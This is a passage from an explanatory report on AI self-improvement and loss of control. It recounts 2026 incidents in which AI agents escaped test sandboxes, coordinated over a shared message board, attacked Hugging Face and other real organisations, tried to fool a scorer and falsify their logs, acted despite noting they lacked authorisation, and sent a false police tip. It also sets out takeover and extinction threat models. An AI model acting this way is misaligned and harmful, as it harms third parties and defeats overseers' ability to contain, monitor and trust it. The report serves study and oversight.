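| p = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | diverges |

With p = 0.5, capability keeps growing, but by a shrinking percentage each year. With p = 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With p = 1.5, capability after t years is 1/(1 − t/4)², which grows without limit as t approaches four, where the denominator reaches zero.

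After one year, the highest and lowest figures differ by less than 15 percent, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. Ord argues more generally that returns over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode.

Because the equation diverges to infinite intelligence in year four, it must stop describing the machine some time before then. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. He lists several limits that real systems might reach first, such as those of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. But these limits may be very high, and the equation could be roughly right for most of the growth up to them.

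Ord also shows that the equation unrealistically assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Real developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is six months, the same calculation with p = 1.5 gives a capability of about 18 in year four. Growth after that is extremely fast, but capability remains finite on every date. Ord proves that it cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last.

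Ord estimates that each generation of improvement takes decades for the machines that print computer chips, months for pre-training, and perhaps seconds for an agent's scaffolding. The quickest loops probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly speed up for a while as machines took over the work, then grow exponentially at a faster but steady rate, and finally level off.

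Whether growth diverges depends on how people measure it. As a system approaches perfect reliability at a task, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity, but its success rate only rises to 100 percent. Similarly, progress in computer chess looks linear on the usual rating scale and exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. An estimate of p is therefore meaningless without the scale used to measure I.

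### How much AI research does AI do?

AI now does a large part of the routine work in AI research and development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose coauthors include Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki, collects the companies' own figures. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few percent of the approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

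OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. But people still choose what to work on, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents produce. People had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

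These figures do not measure how much faster research is going. Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, Thomas Kwa tries to estimate the effect on their research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs a fixed amount of code and of other work, then even instant coding could only double their results, and they would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that code is replacing other kinds of work, or that much of the extra code is worth less. If code can replace other work moderately well, Kwa's formula gives about 2.8 times as much research for eight times the code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

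Asking people directly doesn't work much better. In a survey by METR, technical workers said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, at the median, and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. METR also tried to measure the effect by experiment, but it reported in February 2026 that its data had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

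Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress would speed up if staff worked faster. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as productive, and the company said that progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research strongly disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. If Redwood is right, the feedback could become important with AI systems only slightly better than those Anthropic had in the spring.

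### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more computing power. It measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

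The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. How much each extra point of capability raises research output. Nobody has measured this well.
3. How many points of capability better algorithms bring. Past models suggest a value of about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each point of capability would have to raise research output by at least 15 percent. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point raised their output by 9 percent. The product is then a little under 0.6, which is too low for acceleration to sustain itself yet.

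Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the effect has probably been growing. The rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain, and they list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent, which the loop would already have passed. Using 2.5-fold raises the threshold to about 18 percent.

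*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes that the danger begins when the system of AI and researchers crosses a stability boundary, whether or not the AI is as intelligent as a person. The Morris worm, which had no intelligence, crossed a similar boundary. A very capable AI could stay below the boundary if its improvements were hard to build on.

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. They estimate that a single leading company could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers, if AI systems with expert skills needed no more computing power than today's. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens for a task that takes a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or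 lower.

They then estimate how progress would change, using historical data from three subfields that Ho and Whitfill analysed in 2025. The average corresponds to a p of about 1.4 in the equation above. The first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take 76 percent as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than now. If the series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so the equation must fail soon after it predicts the most dramatic results.

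The data are also thin. In two of the three subfields, the range of likely values includes some for which progress would slow down. Chan and colleagues point out that the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, and including them would make the feedback stronger.

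### What could slow it down?

Researchers find improvements by running experiments, which need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. Millions of automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues write that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest models. It might if small experiments showed what works at a large scale, as they sometimes do. The companies have the best data on this but have published little of it.

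Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the work instantly, while people do the other 10 percent at their old speed. Research then goes ten times as fast, and more computing won't speed it up further. AI would have to take over some of the remaining tasks, and these may be the hardest, such as deciding which ideas are worth pursuing.

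A large training run can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another, unless developers keep improving one model without retraining it from scratch. Ideas also get harder to find. In agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) names the AI researcher François Chollet among those who think such constraints rule out a rapid intelligence explosion.

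Progress might also speed up in only some areas. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such tasks is more likely in the near term than a general one. An AI could then become superhuman at making neural networks efficient while remaining mediocre at running a business or a laboratory. That would still matter for loss of control, because breaking into computers also gives quick, clear feedback.

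Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup began when companies started training models to reason at length, well before AI wrote most of their code, so it is not good evidence that the loop is under way.

### Fast progress and lost control

AI can improve rapidly while people keep the ability to slow it down. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and the computing power used for that kind of training fell sharply. A narrower restriction in August had less effect. OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments, and the computing power used for experiments on that class of models fell by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models took up about 85 percent of the computing power this freed.

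Self-improvement makes the other kinds of runaway harder to correct. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and that larger jumps between models would leave people fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise they need to check it. They acknowledge that AI could speed up safety research too. But safety research would have to speed up at least as much as everything else, and OpenAI says it can't assume this will happen.

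The administrators who fought the Morris worm could take a copy apart and study it for as long as they needed, because the program spreading across the network never changed. If an AI system were helping to build its successors every few weeks, its developers might replace it before the people studying it had finished their analysis.

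## Have AI systems already acted outside human control?

AI systems have acted outside human control, sometimes for days. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and their developers usually found out much later. But in every known case, people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so none was a loss of control in the ordinary sense.

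### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI's case is by far the largest. In July the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag".

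Many of the tasks can't be done. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers' agents can, to find the limits of what the models could do.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and most had no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared one service, which supplied approved software packages and could reach the internet to fetch them.

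For these tests, OpenAI had switched off the filters that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and on most of the coding that agents did for staff, but not on these tests.

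### The warnings from May onwards

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May. The task was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service, failed, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file left a note asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet.

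Staff saw part of this on three occasions before the break-in at Hugging Face:

- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, and also noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
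- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the package service, responders discovered that someone had gained an administrator's powers over it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the holes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, and testing resumed on 7 July.

By the next day the agents had built a new message board.

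### Seven hundred agents

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They counted about 1,200 agents that communicated, and more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never found the board. But of the 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent took part.

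Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort on ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, although early accounts said that they wanted to steal the answers. The version of the test that OpenAI was using did not make this check, so the agents could have handed in their flags days earlier, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

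The agents organised themselves to a degree that surprised the investigators. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the others useful information. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small trials.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. OpenAI quotes one that paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A few refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

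### What it cost and what OpenAI changed

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They then targeted OpenAI's own network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

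Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not link its own agents to the attack until 20 July, the day after a security alert.

OpenAI stopped the tests. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the research model's family, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It paused some training and separated its test computers more strictly from the internet and from each other. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI has also begun to reward models for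 recognising when a task is broken and stopping work on it.

The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that estimate after studying this behaviour, so the monitors may be less effective against new kinds of behaviour.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

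In all four, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic attributed this to a misconfiguration in the tests, which an outside firm, Irregular, had built. So these models, unlike OpenAI's, did not have to break out of anything.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
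| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
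| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |

In July Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

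Experiments had undermined the first explanation. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from several points and changed the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the run's history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic now describes two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning that favours whatever conclusion lets the task continue. It found no sign that the models coordinated, hid what they were doing or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

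The first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is weak evidence of what a model does when it gets the opportunity. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80 percent of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. The newer models always stated first that the exercise was a simulation, and in this case they were right, so nobody knows how well these figures apply to real systems.

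Detection was slow as well. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic's first search missed it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Not every case resulted from a misconfigured test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

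### Meta, Google and a shared supplier

Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the hack to a configuration error that left the internet open. Irregular, which had run this test too, says in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026) that the cause was the "exact same" problem as in Anthropic's case and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

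Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, again during an apparently misconfigured test by Irregular. Google said that the model ended each intrusion after working out that the company was real. According to Willison (2026), Google had known about the incidents since July but thought they did not warrant disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google confirmed them after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

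Because Irregular was involved at three developers, these cases are not independent evidence of how often containment fails. They resemble the CrowdStrike outage, in which one supplier's mistake affected many organisations at once. They are better evidence of how the models behave, since three companies' models had an open connection to the internet and some from each company used it to attack real organisations.

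### The false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic reported another group of unintended actions, this time on ordinary websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and used the form there to tell the police that it might have seen someone near the scene.

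Anthropic attributed the false tip to a gap in Claude's instructions. They forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

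A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, so this is an example of Wiener's old problem of a machine that follows its instructions literally. The model was small and did little harm. Other cases in the same disclosure are harder to attribute to the wording of the instructions. Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach data that the owners were selling. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

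### How well do the accident theories fit?

The OpenAI case looks a lot like one of Perrow's normal accidents. OpenAI thought of its sandboxes as separate, but they shared the package service, so an agent in one could leave something for an agent in another. OpenAI had introduced the service partly as a safeguard, so that sandboxes would not have to contact the public internet directly, but it became their way out. The extra piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor similarly ended up blocking the coolant.

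OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But all three conditions were present together for weeks. The test included impossible tasks, OpenAI had trained its models to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

The warnings fit Vaughan's concept of normalization of deviance, since the advice on 27 June to let the test continue suggests that staff no longer found a sandbox breach alarming. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but one employee's remark is weak evidence of a culture. The evidence of structural secrecy is stronger, since responders had identified the message board in June and the leaders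 of the July response still did not know what it meant.

People also switched off safeguards to run a test, as they did at Chernobyl. The AI test needed the filters off, because otherwise it would have measured the filters rather than the model. But that left only the sandbox to contain the model. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one connected to a package service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

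The theories fit events after 5 July less well because the agents, unlike a stuck valve, could find new ways around a fix. The responders closed the holes they had found, but the agents found others within a day of the restart.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra drew the most alarming conclusion of the three outside investigators. In the reward hacks that researchers knew of six months earlier, a single agent might edit a test so that its program passed. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra said the Hugging Face incident felt more than halfway from those hacks to a full AI takeover.

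She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, not that they will have taken over by then. Such an operation might recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company hands more of its work to AI. Eventually the agents could control how the company develops its next models.

Other observers blame bad testing. Huo (2026), discussing the cases for NPR, attributed them to "basically human error". McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, considers the OpenAI case more about containment than about an attacker. On this reading, the agents cheated because people gave them an impossible task, removed the guardrails and left a way out.

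This second reading explains where the trouble arose. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they had to reason. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, the tendency to attack outside computers fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments, which is hard to explain if the model was trying to take over.

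A missing guardrail explains how an agent could attack Hugging Face, but not why one, once out, would sacrifice its own score to help the others or carry on after writing that the attack was unauthorised. Cotra's reading centres on this behaviour. The hundredfold drop is also less reassuring than it looks, because it would still leave roughly seven of 700 attackers, and it took only one agent to start the message board.

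Training probably explains much of the rest. The behaviour arose while OpenAI was training a new model, which Willison suspected early on was the crucial fact. OpenAI's investigation supports this, since it found that the research model was trained while the first message board and the forbidden internet access were available, and was sometimes rewarded for breaking into parts of its surroundings. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, and thinks the unauthorised cooperation grew out of that. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the attack as a clear example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. If so, the agents were cheating, as the second reading holds, and better isolation would not remove the habit. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also say that security controls alone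 won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

"Halfway" is the weakest part of Cotra's judgement, because nobody has a way to measure how close the agents came to a takeover. The agents went from small cheats to enormous ones within a few months. A takeover would differ in kind from these cheats, because it would require a goal that outlasts the test and a sustained effort to deceive people. Cotra grants that the agents made little effort to hide from humans, but thinks they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer.

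The agents wrote openly about their plans in their chains of thought, where a monitor could have read them. But when Anthropic ran one of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed, so a model can apparently mislead its overseers without intending to.

### What the incidents do not show

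None of the investigations found a wish to hurt anyone. When the OpenAI agents discussed falsifying their records, the reasoning Wijk and colleagues saw was always about the automatic scorer. Some agents objected to emailing a real person under false pretences, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents also did not become independent of their developers. They ran on OpenAI's computers. A large share of them stopped at the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity on the message board then fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. Anthropic reports that in its first three incidents no model tried to copy itself elsewhere.

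The agents defeated attempts to confine them, most clearly when they regained internet access in July, but there is no report of an agent that prevented people from shutting it down. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the OpenAI case probably counts as a "deviation", since it did some harm and was fairly easy to contain once the right people knew about it, although it took from late May to 20 July for them to find out.

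### Who gets to investigate

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove confidential information. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network and how well the company responded. The investigators took no payment, and they write that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they disclosed any important information it removed. But they admit they kept in mind while editing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

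The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

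The companies' own accounts also have gaps. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Anthropic has promised METR wider access for at least eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. A company may also decide to say nothing, as in Google's case, so the number of known incidents is a minimum.

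## Could an escape end in human extinction?

Nobody died in the break-ins of 2026. For humanity to go extinct, all of the more than eight billion people alive would have to die, including those on remote islands who grow or catch nearly everything they eat. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would stop the disaster, why it would reach every group of people, and why any survivors would not recover. Such explanations are rare. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly describe the danger vaguely, without the steps that would lead from today's systems to catastrophe.

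### Six barriers

Sienicki and Sienicki describe six barriers that would have to fail before a misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. The order of the barriers is only illustrative, since some disasters could bypass a barrier and several barriers can work at once.

Alignment comes first, and it fails when a system pursues something its designers would reject, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Such a failure does little harm if the system has few permissions.

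Evaluation should reveal the problem before anyone relies on the system. It can miss the problem if developers test a model alone and later give it tools, memory and less supervision. Even when evaluation works, managers may see an alarming result and release the model anyway.

Containment limits what a system can reach, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that it can fail without any escape. An operator may grant broad access for convenience, or a person may act on bad advice from a system that can only produce text.

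Governance covers the decisions companies and governments make about what to build, release and restrict. A company may recognise a danger and go ahead because it expects its competitors to. This can happen while every institution is functioning normally.

Intervention means trying to stop harm that has already begun. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists what an AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Responders could deny it any of these, but people need most of them too. Cutting the power to stop an AI could endanger billions of people, so officials might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power in advance, so that a shutdown would do less damage and officials would be more willing to order one. Even after a successful shutdown,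 hidden copies of the AI could start up again when the power came back.

The last barrier is preservation and recovery. After most disasters, survivors can rebuild if they keep enough knowledge and can still cooperate. Extinction leaves nobody to rebuild, so avoiding it depends on some people staying alive and being able to have children.

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that the first four barriers can fail together, since all four failed at OpenAI within a few weeks. Intervention worked, but it came late. Nobody has tested recovery from a disaster caused by AI, and the incidents provide almost no evidence about it.

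Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging safety by the chance of recovery alone. Suppose ten catastrophes are equally likely and humanity would recover from nine of them. If new safeguards prevent eight of those nine, half of the remaining catastrophes are fatal, up from a tenth. By that measure the world looks more fragile, but the risk of extinction is unchanged and the total risk of catastrophe is much lower.

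### RAND tries to describe the end

RAND, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, made the most direct attempt to find out whether an AI could get past the last barrier. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published the results in 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer explains their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

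The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. They defined extinction as the death of every human being and examined only whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

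RAND researchers examined nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, which would be cataclysmic but would leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through a pandemic, but they could not tell whether it was likely. The main obstacle to it was that some communities would isolate themselves. Extreme heating was the strongest case for an extinction threat, because it could in principle make the whole planet uninhabitable. But according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers found it unclear what an AI would contribute to the heating.

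In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

1. The aim of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat.
3. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.
4. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of these four features would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, meaning that something would have to be trying to kill everyone. But he considers it plausible that developers could unintentionally create an AI with all four. If such an AI then killed everyone, no human would have intended it, so it would still be an accident in the usual sense.

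The study is useful because it replaces a general worry with requirements that people can check. Its main limitation is that it covers three known dangers, mostly one at a time, though the team recognised that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND team imagined the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI might likewise take control first and could then kill people by any method and at any pace.

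Later events in the Netherlands partly support this. The occupiers went on to murder about three-quarters of the country's Jews, with help from Dutch officials and police. This would have been much harder without control of the country. But the occupiers wanted those people dead. If an AI took control without wanting to kill people, the Observatory's argument would show that it could kill everyone, but would not explain why it would do so.

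### Death as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI try to supply the missing reason in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They do not think an AI would need the aim of causing extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training produces AI systems with aims that nobody chose.
2. If developers keep making AI more capable, it will eventually surpass humanity at everything that matters, including technology and strategy.
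3. An AI can serve almost any set of aims better with more energy and materials, and people use some of both.
4. Keeping people alive, free and healthy is not the best way to achieve almost any of those aims.

In this scenario, the AI puts the world's resources to other uses, and people die. Soares told Clearer Thinking that very smart machines would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect". Humans have wiped out many species in much the same way, by clearing their habitats.

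Waste heat from machines could cause human extinction without any plan to kill. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity currently uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, the heat from machines would take more than four centuries to match the heat from the sun. If robots built more robots and the whole industry doubled every year, it would take about 13 years. The planet would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now, which would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to roughly 70°C. RAND found that none of the three threats it studied could cause extinction unless someone intended it, but it did not examine an industry that grows without limit.

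People would notice the heat in this example long before it killed them, so it could cause extinction only if they were unable to stop the growth. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have defeated humanity by then. Their argument about side effects explains why people might die after losing control completely, but it depends on a separate argument that people would lose control.

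Soares gives another reason in *But why would the AI kill us?* People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second might be a serious rival to the first. Killing people could be easier than protecting everything against whatever they build next. In this version the AI kills people deliberately, but only as a means to something else. The argument is weakest in its claim that killing could be easier. People can't build a superintelligence without advanced chips and large data centres, so an AI that controlled those would have little to fear from them, and people would be permanently disempowered but alive.

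In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, but that on the current path it will kill everyone "with high probability".

### Can an AI do without people?

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because people do nearly all the work of fueling and repairing power stations and replacing worn-out chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, debates with Lee when this will change. She calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, factories, chip plants and power stations, along with the robots that work in them. She thinks an AI would have to be self-sufficient to carry out a full extinction.

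Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots. Lee thinks robots' hands are far less capable than human hands and that robots break down too often. He cites a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere and needed no great technical breakthrough to do so. Six years later the company had grown, but its robots were still not everywhere. Cotra thinks poor AI holds robots back more than poor hardware does, so better AI would quickly make existing robots more useful.

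Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the world's chip factories vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this kind of work, and that more intelligent systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

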